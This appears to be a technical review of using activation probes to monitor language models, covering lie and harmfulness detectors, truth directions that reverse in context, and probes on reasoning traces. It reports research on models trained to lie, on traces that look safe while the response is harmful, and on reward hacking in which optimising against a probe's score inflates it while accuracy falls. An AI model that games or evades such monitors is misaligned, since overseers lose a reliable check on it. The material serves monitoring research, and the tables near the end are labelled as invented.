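The standard check for cue learning is a text-only baseline, a classifier trained on the same labels as the probe but using only the words. The usual version counts how often each word occurs in a text, gives rare words more weight than common ones (TF-IDF), and predicts the label from these weighted counts with logistic regression. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) states that a probe is evidence about a model's internals only to the extent that it beats the strongest baseline.

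The probe should be compared with the strongest baseline, because a weak one makes the probe look better than it is. Tsatsos tested four baselines on XSTest. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.508, single words 0.679, words plus adjacent pairs 0.680, and sequences of three to five characters 0.728. More labelled data can also strengthen a baseline. Lee and Kondor found that a word-count classifier for toxic text reached 0.904 with about 5,000 labelled examples and 0.836 with 500.

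The margin between probes and word counts varies a great deal between concepts. For sentiment, Lee and Kondor got 0.97 from a transferred probe and 0.83 from word counts, which can't capture that "not bad" is praise. For sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, the margin is much smaller. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), word counts reached 0.84 to 0.97, only 0.01 to 0.08 below the activation probes. The dataset isn't enough to determine whether the probes relied on word counts or something else, so a high score on it is weak evidence of how well a probe will do on text that is worded differently.

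A probe on reasoning traces needs to be compared with a text baseline that also takes the trace as input. *Why2Speak* (2026), which probes models for a coming decision to intervene, used a word-count classifier that was given only the prompt. The probes beat this classifier modestly before the model reasoned and by a wide margin afterwards. But the later activations also reflected everything the model had written since the prompt, so some of the extra information may have been available from the words of the trace.

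Word counts also miss features specific to traces. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) compares its probes with a longer list of features: a step's position in the trace, how many tokens, numbers and arithmetic symbols it contains, how much it repeats earlier steps, how closely it matches the prompt, and whether it contains certain stock phrases. If a probe can't predict which steps are important better than these features can, it may only be detecting surface properties such as a step's position and its arithmetic symbols.

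An auditor who reuses a base-model probe on reasoning traces needs two text classifiers as baselines. The first is fitted on the same short texts as the probe and then applied to the traces. If it does well on the short texts but fails on the traces, the vocabulary that went with the label in the short texts no longer does so in the traces, and a probe that also fails there probably depended on that vocabulary. The second is fitted on the traces and compared with a probe refitted on them. Without this comparison, the auditor could miss that the refitted probe beats the original by picking up stock phrases in one model's traces, and would then judge the original too harshly.

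## Can a direction change its meaning as the context grows?

The text before the scored words can change what a probe's direction separates, so the probe can fail even when the weights and the scored words stay the same. In some conversations, true and false answers swap sides along the direction, and the probe ranks false answers above true ones. The known cases come from conversations and short prompts. There seems to be no published test for this reversal inside a reasoning trace.

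### Reversals during a conversation

The clearest case is in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, where Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) studied Gemma 3 27B-IT, an open chat model. They had a language model write yes/no questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was right, which kept "yes" from being a cue for truth. They gave Gemma each question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No", with no text before the question, and recorded the activation at the answer token. They then fitted a logistic regression on these activations to get a factuality direction.

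They then measured how well the direction separated right answers from wrong ones with a margin score:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

The sum runs over the questions q, a⁺ is the factual answer, a⁻ is the non-factual one, and φ is the probe's score, w·x + b. The constant b cancels, so a negative margin means the ranking has reversed, at least on balance, and a new cut-off would not fix this. A few questions with large gaps can dominate the sum.

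In the first experiment, a user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two example exchanges with false answers follow. The announcement alone considerably shrank the margin on held-out questions, and adding the examples made it negative. An ethics direction fitted the same way also reversed.

Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their direction tracked the answer the model treated as appropriate, which is normally the true one. They refitted it after adding opposite-day versions of the general questions to the training set, still labelled by the facts. The new direction was robust to the opposite-day prompt, and they used it for their main experiments.

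It still reversed in longer conversations. The researchers replayed two scripts as though Gemma had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, a model explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The margin for general questions stayed roughly where it was, but for questions about the conversation's own topic it became negative. Gemma's answers changed in much the same way, as the share it got right shows:

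| Questions about | No earlier text | Opposite day | After the consciousness script | After the chakras script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

Drift with position can't explain this result, because the general and topical questions came after the same conversation, at about the same position, and only the topical ones reversed.

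Gemma had written neither script, so the reversal doesn't require the model's own words. The result was similar when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing. Stories had much less effect. A science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun barely moved the margin, and a story about a language model that gains consciousness moved it only somewhat more. Lampinen and colleagues think that the representations adapt to the role the model is playing, and that an openly fictional story doesn't give it a role to play.

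A correction undid only part of the change. When the researchers ended the chakras script with an exchange in which the model criticises its earlier answers, the margin for the chakras questions moved a long way back but did not become clearly positive. A retraction in a reasoning trace, such as "wait, that's wrong", might likewise leave some of the retracted claim's effect in place, though nobody has checked.

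The study covers only a few conversations, all of them dramatic. Whether a language model has experiences is disputed, so for the consciousness questions "factual" means the answer the researchers chose. The chakras script has less of this problem. The researchers chose the layer partly by how well general questions could be read inside the target conversations, which favours the finding that those questions stay readable. But the ordering of the conditions was the same at every layer where factuality was readable. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion one. Qwen3 14B reproduced the opposite-day reversal, but it answered the consciousness questions at chance even with no earlier text, so there was no baseline to compare the longer conversations with.

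### Did the direction ever mean truth?

Alternatively, the direction's meaning may never have changed. With no earlier text, the true answer and the answer expected of the model are the same, so a probe fitted on such examples could have learned either. If it learned the expected answer, its scores will reverse as soon as the context makes a false answer the expected one.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and give the opposite value to a rival. Reinforcement learning taught Gemma-2-9B to lie to every rival. A truth probe fitted only on conversations with allies got an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, an almost perfect reversal. A probe fitted on both kinds got 1.000 on the same activations. The two probes' directions had a cosine of 0.53 to 0.59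 in the four reward-trained models where Jayabahu compared them, so the second probe was not just the first with its sign flipped.

With allies, the labels "true bit" and "prescribed answer" are identical, so a probe fitted to one is also fitted to the other. With rivals, the labels are exact opposites, so that probe's AUROCs against the two labels must add up to one. A probe that reverses, scoring far below chance for truth, therefore scores equally far above chance for the prescribed answer.

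This matters when deciding whether reinforcement learning caused a truth probe to fail. Jayabahu cites an experiment in which the average AUC of deception probes outside their own domain fell to 0.376 after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The drop suggests that training taught the model to hide what it knows, but perfect confusion between the two labels produces the same result. Jayabahu does not claim that label confusion caused this failure. The game is also very simple, with one-token answers and a prompt that usually states the bit outright, and the better probe had about twice as much training data.

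Jayabahu's results also complicate the use of a refitted probe as a ceiling. Llama-3.1-8B played the game under 14 differently worded system prompts. Probes refitted for each prompt on conversations with allies scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on conversations with rivals, while a single frozen probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000. For one prompt, both probes were perfect on held-out ally conversations, but with rivals the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986. A refitted probe is therefore a safe ceiling only if its training texts separate the concept from the features that usually accompany it.

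Published lie detectors often fail this requirement. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them on three chat models playing characters such as a flat-earther. Many failed, especially when the true and false answers both appeared under the character's prompt. The paper also introduced test sets in which the false answer was more likely, matched a character's private belief, or followed a formatting instruction that the true answer broke. Every earlier probe failed at least one of these tests. A simple linear probe trained on elementary facts, with some answers breaking an instruction, passed all three and did best overall.

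So there seems to be a direction that keeps tracking the truth in at least some misleading contexts, and whether a researcher finds it depends on the texts used to fit it. Adding one misleading context to those texts isn't enough, since Lampinen and colleagues did that and their direction still reversed in other conversations.

A model can also say false things without any reversal. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, who would have accepted claims now known to be false. They scaled their truth probe so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. Fine-tuning the model on answers in character raised the scores of false claims the figure would have believed by only 0.05. Prompting alone also left the model's representation of truth largely intact,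 although false claims the figure would have believed scored higher than those the figure would have rejected. Unlike in the chakras script, the model had not first asserted the claims over a long exchange. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may track how likely a statement is to appear.

### Reversal over layers

*Representations in Motion* tracks how a factuality direction changes across a model's layers at a single token. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct either to answer honestly or to lie about simple statements, and computed a factuality direction for each condition at every layer. The two directions were nearly parallel in the early layers, but the lying direction began to turn around layer 9 and pointed almost opposite to the honest one by the late layers. The experiment did not follow a direction from earlier tokens to later ones, so it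 is not evidence that a direction's meaning changes as a text grows.

Yang and colleagues measured rotation as the largest drop in cosine from any layer in the first half of the model to any layer in the second half. Picking the largest drop inflates the number, so they compared it with the drops they got after shuffling the true and false labels. For lying, the average drop was 1.45 out of a possible 2, with p below 0.0001. For flattering agreement with a user's wrong opinion, it was 1.16, but p was 0.632, so shuffled labels usually produced drops as large. Wrong answers that came from ignorance were meant to be a control without rotation, but their drop was also significant. The finding is therefore solid for instructed lying but doubtful for agreement with the user.

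A fixed probe's reading can therefore depend on the choice of layer. A middle layer may still represent the fact when a late layer already represents the lie. For example, those of Jayabahu's probes that reversed at the end of the network had been perfect at earlier layers. Moving to an earlier layer would not have helped with the chakras script, where the reversal was present at every layer where factuality could be read.

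Ordinary context also rotates the truth direction. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) computed the difference between a model's activations for true and false completions, both with and without a relevant passage before them, and measured the angle between the two results. In four chat models, the two directions were almost perpendicular in early layers and closest in the middle layers, but the angle never reached zero. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training produced larger angles than passages that agreed with it. They did not test whether a probe fitted without the passage still worked with it, and this can't be determined from the angle alone.

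### What should a probe output after "suppose x is even"?

Reasoning traces contain many false sentences that are not mistakes. Suppose the problem gives an integer x whose square is odd and asks for a proof that x is odd. A model might write the following:

| Sentence in the trace | True of x? | True if x is even? |
|---|---|---|
| Suppose x is even. | No | Yes |
| Then x = 2k for some integer k. | No | Yes |
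| So x² = 4k², which is even. | No | Yes |
| But x² is odd. | Yes | Contradicts the line above |
| So x is odd. | Yes | The assumption has been dropped |

A truth probe could reasonably give the first three sentences a low score because they are false of x, or a high score because each follows from the assumption the model has just made. Small changes in wording can also change the label, since the three false sentences can be condensed into "If x is even, then x² is even", which is true.

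The model's belief can differ from both the truth of a sentence and the model's current assumption. Von Klinski and colleagues define a model's default belief as what the ordinary assistant consistently answers when it has no reason to lie, and they check this by sampling five answers to each question. In the easy proof above, the model presumably believes that x is odd from the start. In a harder problem, it may write "suppose the answer is 17" because it has no settled belief. The answer may then not be 17, even though the model is currently assuming that it is and has not decided what it believes.

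The right output depends on what the auditor is looking for. An auditor checking for mistakes needs to know whether a step follows from the current assumptions, so the three sentences should pass. To detect deception, the auditor needs to compare assertions with beliefs and should leave those sentences out, because a supposition is not an assertion.

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to this case. The researchers fitted probes on Llama-2-7B using conclusions alone, then added a premise before each conclusion, which the prompt called correct or incorrect. On school science questions, a logistic regression probe gave the conclusions an average probability of 0.50 with no premise, 0.78 after a supporting premise called correct, and 0.59 after the same premise called incorrect. If the probe had reflected only whether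 the model represented the premise as true, the last two figures would have been equal. If it had reflected only what the prompt called the premise, the last figure should have been no higher than 0.50. The probe evidently reflected both. Unrelated premises also changed its output, by about 90% as much as relevant ones.

Schouten and colleagues also found that, in the later layers of OLMo-7B, the instruction-tuned version followed the prompt's assertions more closely than the base version did. If reasoning training has a similar effect, the same probe, applied to the same sentence of the same trace, might track the facts in the base model and the current assumption in the reasoning model.

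A probe can disagree with the labels without being wrong, because the two may track different kinds of truth. Imagine 100 sentences from traces, of which 60 are true, 20 are mistakes, and 20 are false but follow correctly from a false assumption. A probe that perfectly tracks what is true under the current assumption gives 80 sentences a high score and the 20 mistakes a low one. If the labels record plain truth, its AUROC is 0.75, because it can't separate the 60 true sentences from the 20 that follow from the assumption. If the labels instead follow the assumption, a probe that tracks plain truth perfectly gets 0.875.

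Published labelling rules would treat the proof about x differently:

- In *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), a step is an error if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before, and everything after the first error counts as wrong. Read literally, this condemns the whole proof from its first line.
- Under the rules of *Beyond the First Error* (2025), a step built on an error is wrong and a step that corrects it is right. The proof would start wrong and become right near the end.
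- The annotators for *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) did not count a candidate that a trace tries, tests and abandons as an error, so they would probably have accepted every line.

People also find it hard to pick out the exact sentence with an error. In that last project, pairwise agreement between annotators was 0.859 on whether a trace contained an error but only 0.434 on which step it was in. Per-token labels are even less reliable, because a label for the sentence "x is even" also covers the tokens "x is", which have no truth value until the word "even" appears.

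Such passages are common enough to matter. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) labelled the steps of 1,260 traces in mathematics, science and argumentation, mostly with language models. They found 161 proofs by contradiction and 2,514 places where a model tried one assumption after another to search through the options. Together these made up 41.9% of all assumption steps. The same annotation could mark which sentences depend on an assumption, so an auditor could report a probe's AUROC separately inside and outside those passages.

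### How to tell a reversal from a learned cue

Some researchers have probed for correctness inside traces, but not for reversal. *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports up to 85% accuracy at judging single steps, with false steps written by another model. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) reports that correctness is readable along the traces of small models trained from scratch. Neither result shows whether a direction fitted outside an assumption still works inside one. The conversation experiments don't clearly predict the outcome either. The word "suppose" openly marks a pretence, as a story does, and stories had little effect. But the model then reasons from the assumption in its own voice, as it does in the conversations that caused reversals.

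A test would have to rule out cue learning, so the scored sentence should stay the same, say "x² is even", while only the text before it changes. Lampinen and colleagues did this with their questions, so cues in the scored words can't explain their result, though cues in the conversation might. For a trace, the earlier text could take several forms:

- "Suppose x is even."
- "Take the case x = 2k", which makes the same assumption in other words.
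- "Suppose y is even", which has nothing to do with x.
- "Suppose x is even", followed by the contradiction and the conclusion that x is odd.

If the probe follows the assumption, the sentence should score high after the first two versions and low after the others. If it has learned a cue such as "suppose", the first and third should score alike and the second should differ. The version about y is essential because unrelated premises changed the scores of Schouten and colleagues' probes so much.

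Even a clear result would not show whether the direction changed its meaning or had always tracked what the context treats as true. To find out, a researcher could fit a new probe on sentences, some written under an assumption and some not, labelled by whether they are actually true, and test it on kinds of assumption that were not in the fitting data. If the new probe stays accurate, the old one had picked up something correlated with truth, and fitting on better texts would fix the problem. If every such probe reverses in some new context, no fixed direction tracks truth throughout a trace, and the auditor would need a probe that takes the current assumption into account.

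## Can a probe fitted on reasoning traces read them?

Probes fitted on reasoning traces can usually read them, at least to predict whether an answer will be harmful or correct, and they work best when they use more than one token. Most studies of these probes don't compare them with older ones, so they show what information the traces contain but provide little evidence about why a probe fitted on base-model text would miss it.

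### The refitting test

An auditor whose base-model probe fails on traces can collect labelled traces, run them through the reasoning model, fit a new probe of the same type at the same layer, and score it on held-out problems. Suppose the old probe gets an AUROC of 0.60 and the new one gets 0.90. The class separations are then 0.36 and 1.81, so the old probe captures about a fifth of the separation that a linear probe can reach. This would mean that the activations contain the information and the old probe does poorly because its weight vector w is wrong for traces.

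We can't tell from this test why the old w is wrong, because the new probe was fitted with both a different model and different text.

A refit may fail because the concept is absent, or because the auditor had too few labelled traces, read the wrong layer or used the wrong kind of probe. A refit may also appear to succeed because the new probe detects a shortcut, such as the length of the trace, instead of the concept.

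Even two refitted probes can score the same activations differently. Subhnil and colleagues compared wrong traces that one bad step had ruined with wrong traces that another attempt would have rescued. A probe trained on whether the final answer was correct scored the ruined trace higher 76% of the time. A second probe on the same layers, trained on how often fresh continuations of a wrong trace reached the right answer, did so only 40% of the time. The probes also had different training schedules, so the labels may not fully explain the difference.

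### Predicting the final answer partway through

*Reasoning Theater* has the clearest case of a refit that fails with one kind of probe and succeeds with another. The researchers recorded traces from DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on 5,280 four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected test of general knowledge. For each model and layer, they trained a separate attention probe (one that learns which tokens to weight) to predict the option the model eventually chose, whether or not it was right. They trained on random prefixes of each trace so that the probe could make a prediction at any point.

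On held-out questions, the best attention probe for R1 was right 88.0% of the time, averaged over all positions in the trace. A linear probe reading one token at a time got 31.9%, and an attention probe trained on random labels got 28.2%, which is about chance. The model's current answer apparently isn't readable at every token, so a probe has to find the tokens where it is. An auditor who refitted only the linear probe might conclude that the answer wasn't there.

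The R1 probe also worked without refitting on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where its accuracy was 67.8%. Further training on about 20 of those questions made no difference. Some of the drop from 88.0% may not be due to the probe, since on hard questions the model's answer may not have been fixed until late in the trace.

To check whether the probe could predict the answer before the text revealed it, the researchers gave the same partial traces to Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked which option the model was heading for. On the easier MMLU questions, the probe predicted the answer much earlier than Gemini did. For one history question, the probe was over 90% confident before the reasoning began, and its confidence didn't change as R1 went through all four options three times. On GPQA, the probe and Gemini improved at similar rates. The gap on MMLU is probably somewhat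 exaggerated, because the prompt told Gemini not to solve the question itself and to answer "N/A" when the text gave no clear sign.

The probe's confidence is accurate enough to use for stopping reasoning early. Stopping R1 when the probe reached 95% confidence, and taking the probe's answer, saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the accuracy. On GPQA, stopping at 80% confidence saved half the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy.

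### Harmful answers and the choice of training text

*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* comes closer to the auditor's problem because it compares probes fitted on traces with probes fitted on other text. It covers seven reasoning models, from the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families plus DeepSeek-AI's distilled Llama-8B. The probes predict from the prompt and the trace whether the model's final response will be harmful. They are small neural networks that combine several layers, which makes them more flexible than linear probes.

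The researchers fitted each probe on four kinds of text and tested all of them on the same model's traces. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the seven models.

| What the researchers fitted the probe on | Last token only | Average pooling | Max pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own prompts and traces | 0.855 | 0.954 | 0.960 |
| Messages from public safety datasets, in chat format | 0.787 | 0.924 | 0.940 |
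| The same messages inside a question asking whether they are harmful | 0.705 | 0.931 | 0.921 |
| Only the responses, inside such a question | 0.533 | 0.844 | 0.878 |

With max pooling, a probe fitted on ordinary dataset messages scored only 0.02 below one fitted on the model's own traces. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so this is some of the best evidence that a probe can still work when the text changes. With last-token reading, the gap was 0.07, and it grew to 0.15 for messages placed inside a question, so a poor choice of pooling made the change of text look much more damaging.

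Two features of the experiment probably make the result look better than it is. The probes read the prompt as well as the trace, and a harmful request is itself a good sign that a harmful response may follow. In addition, the dataset probes were fitted on the datasets' own labels, while the trace probes were fitted on labels for what each model went on to do. The averages also hide a weaker result for the two Gemma models, where max-pooled probes fitted on messages inside a question scored 0.862 and 0.817, compared with 0.963 and 0.934 for probes fitted on traces.

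Running the probe at every token gives a curve of scores, which the paper calls a trajectory. Without pooling, the score (a probability between 0 and 1) changed by 0.26 on average from one token to the next, so the score at any single token meant little. The researchers summarised the pooled curves by features such as their trend, their peaks and how long they stayed high, and trained a second classifier on those features. This helped most when the first probe did badly. On Aegis, another safety dataset, a probe fitted on WildGuardMix tended to rank Gemma-4-12B's traces in the wrong order, with an AUROC of 0.307. The trajectory classifier reached 0.802 without any Aegis data and 0.933 when fitted on Aegis.

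Language models that read the written trace did worse than the probe. The best of the three had an average AUROC of 0.82, but unlike the probe, it didn't have access to the prompt. In 3% to 12% of cases, the trace looked safe but the response was harmful. The probes caught only about 40% of these cases at a false-alarm rate of 5%, so they don't solve the problem of misleading traces.

### Moving to traces about something else

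A probe fitted on traces can still fail on other traces from the same model. In 2026, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues released nine trace-analysis tasks that test this, most of them using Qwen3-32B. The tasks include predicting whether the model will stop reasoning within 100 tokens, whether it agreed with a user only because the user had stated an opinion, and whether it copied a hint attributed to a Stanford professor.

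A single continuation is a noisy label because the model might do something else on another attempt. So for the stopping task, the researchers sampled 50 continuations from the same point in the trace and kept the example for testing only if at least 45 agreed.

The study compared three kinds of probe (linear, attention and sparse autoencoder) with a word-count classifier and with GPT-5.2 reading the trace. The main score is the share of positives correctly identified multiplied by the share of negatives correctly identified, so random guessing gives 0.25 and perfect classification gives 1. Each method had one test on familiar material and one on unfamiliar material.

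On the stopping task, all the probes had AUROCs above 0.90 on mathematics puzzles, even when trained only on other subjects. GPT-5.2 did worse than chance on these puzzles because it nearly always predicted that the model was about to stop.

Results on other tasks were poor. A linear probe for detecting agreement with the user scored 0.81 on moral dilemmas, the material it was fitted on, but fell to about chance when the question was whether a comment was sarcastic. Its AUROC fell less, so much of the loss came from a cut-off that didn't suit the new material. On the hint task, attention probes did best on unfamiliar material, at 0.67, while the word-count classifier fell from 0.65 to 0.40. The worst drop was in estimating how undecided the model was partway through a trace. An attention probe explained 42% of the variation on familiar questions, but on unfamiliar ones it did much worse than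 guessing the average.

The weights never changed and all the text came from traces, so a change of subject was enough to break these probes. Refitting on traces therefore repairs a probe for the kind of trace it was refitted on, and an auditor should test it on other kinds before relying on it. Each task used a single model, so the results may not hold for other models. Word counts are also worth considering as an alternative, since they and attention probes were the only methods that clearly beat chance on unfamiliar material across the seven main tasks.

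### Before and after reinforcement learning

Two projects bear on whether reasoning training makes traces harder to read, and neither finds that the information disappears. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Stanford student project, used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. The project started with a version of Qwen2.5-0.5B already fine-tuned on worked solutions. A hundred steps of reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct equations, raised the model's success rate on 50 test puzzles from 28.6% to 53.5%.

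They fitted a logistic regression on the activation at the marker that closes the trace to predict whether the answer would be right. They refitted it for each version of the model and tested it on puzzles outside the fitting data. Its AUROC rose from 0.912 before reinforcement learning to 0.982 after it, though a table in the same report gives 0.904 and 0.980. The improvement was specific to the end of the trace. On phrases that claim success, such as "this works", the AUROC fell from 0.887 to 0.852, and on random tokens it stayed at 0.562.

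Unlike most others, the project also tested an old probe on the trained model without refitting it. This probe, fitted before reinforcement learning, scored 0.953. Measured by d', it kept 80% of the separation that the refitted probe found, and it did better than it had on its original model. Tsatsos saw the same pattern after distillation, when a cleaner separation made up for a partly wrong direction. In this project, though, the old probe was fitted on traces, so the comparison did not test transfer from short prompts to long reasoning. The model was also tiny, and the training was brief and covered one kind of puzzle.

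Some of the probe's high score came from style. Yeung and Ramaswamy ran the training again with the probe's score as the only reward. The average score rose to 0.99, while accuracy on the first answer fell from 29% to 7%. Every trace now contained several stock phrases such as "step by step". The number of these phrases had correlated with correctness at 0.32 after ordinary reinforcement learning, and the correlation was 0.03 after this training. Style can't explain all of the score, however. In 490 traces where the model replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, a similar probe's average score dropped from 0.86 to 0.15.

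The evidence for harm comes from a 2026 workshop paper, *Hyperbolic Geometry of Reasoning*, which reports that ordinary probes degrade in the last layers of DeepSeek-R1 but not in Qwen2.5. *What Hyperbolic Geometry Reveals About How LLMs Reason*, by the same author, explains that this "DeepSeek-R1" is the 7B Qwen model distilled from R1's traces, so the result is about distillation.

The data were 1,000 logic problems that take one to five steps of reasoning. Each probe mapped activations into a five-dimensional space where the distance between two problems should match the difference in their number of steps. Each model and layer had its own probes, some in flat space and some in hyperbolic space, a curved space that has more room towards its edge and so suits branching structures. The score is a rank correlation, where 1 means perfect order.

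In the final layer, the flat probe scored 0.488 on the distilled model and 0.955 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The hyperbolic probe scored 0.967 on both, so the information was still there in a form the flat probe couldn't use. Up to layer 21 of 28, the flat probe scored roughly 0.97 on the distilled model, so an auditor could use it on a middle layer instead. The experiments ran both models at 4 bits per weight, which may have changed the activations, and didn't test a probe fitted on one model on the other.

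### Fifty thousand tokens from five hundred questions

Traces supply a huge number of activations, which makes a refitted probe look better tested than it is. Suppose an auditor takes the last 100 tokens from each of 500 traces. That gives 50,000 activations but only 500 questions and 500 labels. Let N be the number of traces, m the number of tokens from each, and ρ the correlation between a probe's errors on two tokens of the same trace. The tokens are then worth about

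N·m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent samples. With ρ = 0.5, the 50,000 tokens are worth about 990. A naive calculation would put the standard error of an accuracy near 50% at 0.2 percentage points, when it is really about 1.6.

Splitting the data by token is a more serious mistake. A linear probe in 4,096 dimensions can generally separate 500 points however they are labelled. If tokens from the same trace appear in both the fitting data and the test data, the probe can learn to recognise the question and repeat its label. It will then score well on the test even if the labels are random. Keeping every token of a trace, and every attempt at the same problem, on one side of the split prevents this.

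Subhnil and colleagues, Yeung and Ramaswamy, and Ivanova and colleagues all split their data by problem or question. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) went further and used only one attempt per task. Fitting the same probe on random labels, as *Reasoning Theater* did, is a useful check because that probe would score above chance if the split were leaky.

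### When the text gives the answer away

If a trace contains "so the answer is B", the activations after that sentence reflect it, and a probe that predicts B from them finds nothing a reader would miss. Cutting the trace before the answer helps, but other clues remain in the text. Subhnil and colleagues compared their correctness probe with a classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model went back over its work and where the final answer appeared. The probe had an AUROC of 0.81 on both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, while the text classifier had 0.78 and 0.77. The difference was real but smaller than the 0.05 minimum the researchers had set in advance.

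Early in a trace, a probe can't rely on a leaked answer, but it can use information about the question. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that a linear probe predicted eventual correctness with an AUROC above 0.80 after eight tokens of reasoning. The best baseline, which combined the trace's length so far with the model's uncertainty about the next token, reached 0.59. Eight tokens contain hardly any reasoning to judge, so the probe has probably learned which questions the model tends to get wrong. The code study supports this, since its probe predicted success with an AUROC of 0.881 before the model had written anything, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. Such a probe could help decide which questions to check, but it wouldn't help find the step where a trace went wrong.

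Leakage can also make the comparison with text readers unfair. Ivanova and colleagues describe a test with questions about the start of a trace, which is hidden. The text reader sees only the rest, but the probe's activations still carry information about the hidden part. They call this text inversion.

Trace length and class balance can also make probe results misleading. Longer traces are more likely to be near their end, so for the stopping task Ivanova and colleagues matched the number of positive and negative test examples within each 500-token band. In *Why2Speak*, where a model decides whether to speak up in a conversation, speaking was right in about 13% of cases. A probe that always predicted silence would be about 87% accurate but have a chance-level AUROC of 0.5.

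## What happens when the same trace is run through both models?

When an auditor runs the same traces through both the base model and the reasoning model, any difference in a probe's scores comes from the weights, because the text is identical. Scoring the base model on short texts as well as traces then shows how much of the probe's failure comes from the text alone. No published study seems to have done all of this with a probe fitted on short base-model text and a model trained by reinforcement learning. Several have done parts of it, and their results mostly suggest that the text matters more than the weights. But the most direct of these studies refitted its probes for every condition, so it doesn't show how much performance a probe loses without refitting.

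### One probe and four cells

An auditor has a probe for harmful requests that was fitted on short requests in the base model and is not refitted. The auditor tests it on new short requests and on traces, each consisting of one of those new requests followed by the reasoning model's reply. Both kinds of text are run through both models, and the auditor scores the probe in each of the four combinations. The layer, the pooling rule and any rescaling of coordinates stay the same throughout.

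Both models read the finished trace without generating any text. Each activation depends only on the token itself and the tokens before it, so one pass over the trace reproduces the activations the reasoning model had while writing it, provided the special markers around the reasoning are kept. Leaving them out for both models, as Tsatsos did with prompts, slightly changes the reasoning model's activations, so running that model again with the markers is a sensible check.

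Let d'(model, text) be the fixed probe's class separation in one cell. The effects are differences between cells:

text effect = d'(base, trace) − d'(base, short)

model effect = d'(reasoning, short) − d'(base, short)

interaction = [d'(reasoning, trace) − d'(base, trace)] − [d'(reasoning, short) − d'(base, short)]

The effect of the new weights, the effect of the new text and their interaction add up to the total change, d'(reasoning, trace) − d'(base, short). The interaction is the extra change that appears only when the new weights are run on the new text.

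These differences should be measured in d' rather than AUROC, because AUROC compresses differences near its maximum, and an interaction can appear on one scale but not the other.

Each cell also needs a refitted probe as its ceiling, with the same layer, pooling and number of fitting texts. Finally, the auditor chooses a cut-off that flags 5% of harmless short requests in the base model and records how many harmless texts it flags in every other cell. The auditor then resets the cut-off to flag 5% of harmless texts in each cell and records how many harmful texts the probe catches.

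With 250 harmful and 250 harmless requests, the standard error of each d' is about 0.1. If the cells were independent, the standard error of the interaction would be about 0.2, so the experiment could miss an interaction of 0.3. Using the same requests in all four cells cancels part of this error, because a request that is unusually hard in one cell tends to be hard in the others. To estimate the remaining error, the auditor should resample whole requests, not tokens.

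### Two invented results

The two tables below are invented. In both, the probe works well on short text in the base model and badly on traces in the reasoning model. The first and last rows are the same in both tables, so only the middle rows show what went wrong.

Invented table 1, text shift:

| Model and text | Fixed probe, d' (AUROC) | Refitted probe, d' | Harmless flagged at old cut-off | Harmful caught after resetting to 5% |
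|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, short | 2.0 (0.92) | 2.1 | 5% | 64% |
| Reasoning, short | 1.9 (0.91) | 2.2 | 8% | 60% |
| Base, trace | 0.7 (0.69) | 1.8 | 26% | 17% |
| Reasoning, trace | 0.6 (0.66) | 1.9 | 28% | 15% |

Invented table 2, model change:

| Model and text | Fixed probe, d' (AUROC) | Refitted probe, d' | Harmless flagged at old cut-off | Harmful caught after resetting to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
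| Base, short | 2.0 (0.92) | 2.1 | 5% | 64% |
| Reasoning, short | 0.8 (0.71) | 2.2 | 25% | 20% |
| Base, trace | 1.8 (0.90) | 1.9 | 8% | 56% |
| Reasoning, trace | 0.6 (0.66) | 1.9 | 28% | 15% |

In table 1, the text effect is −1.3, the model effect is −0.1 and the interaction is zero. The original probe fails on traces even in the base model, before any reasoning training. The refitted probes do well everywhere, so the information is still in the activations. A new cut-off for the original probe doesn't help much because its ranking is poor. The fix is to fit a new probe on traces in the base model. The auditor can test it on the reasoning model's traces, where its d' should be close to the ceiling of 1.9.

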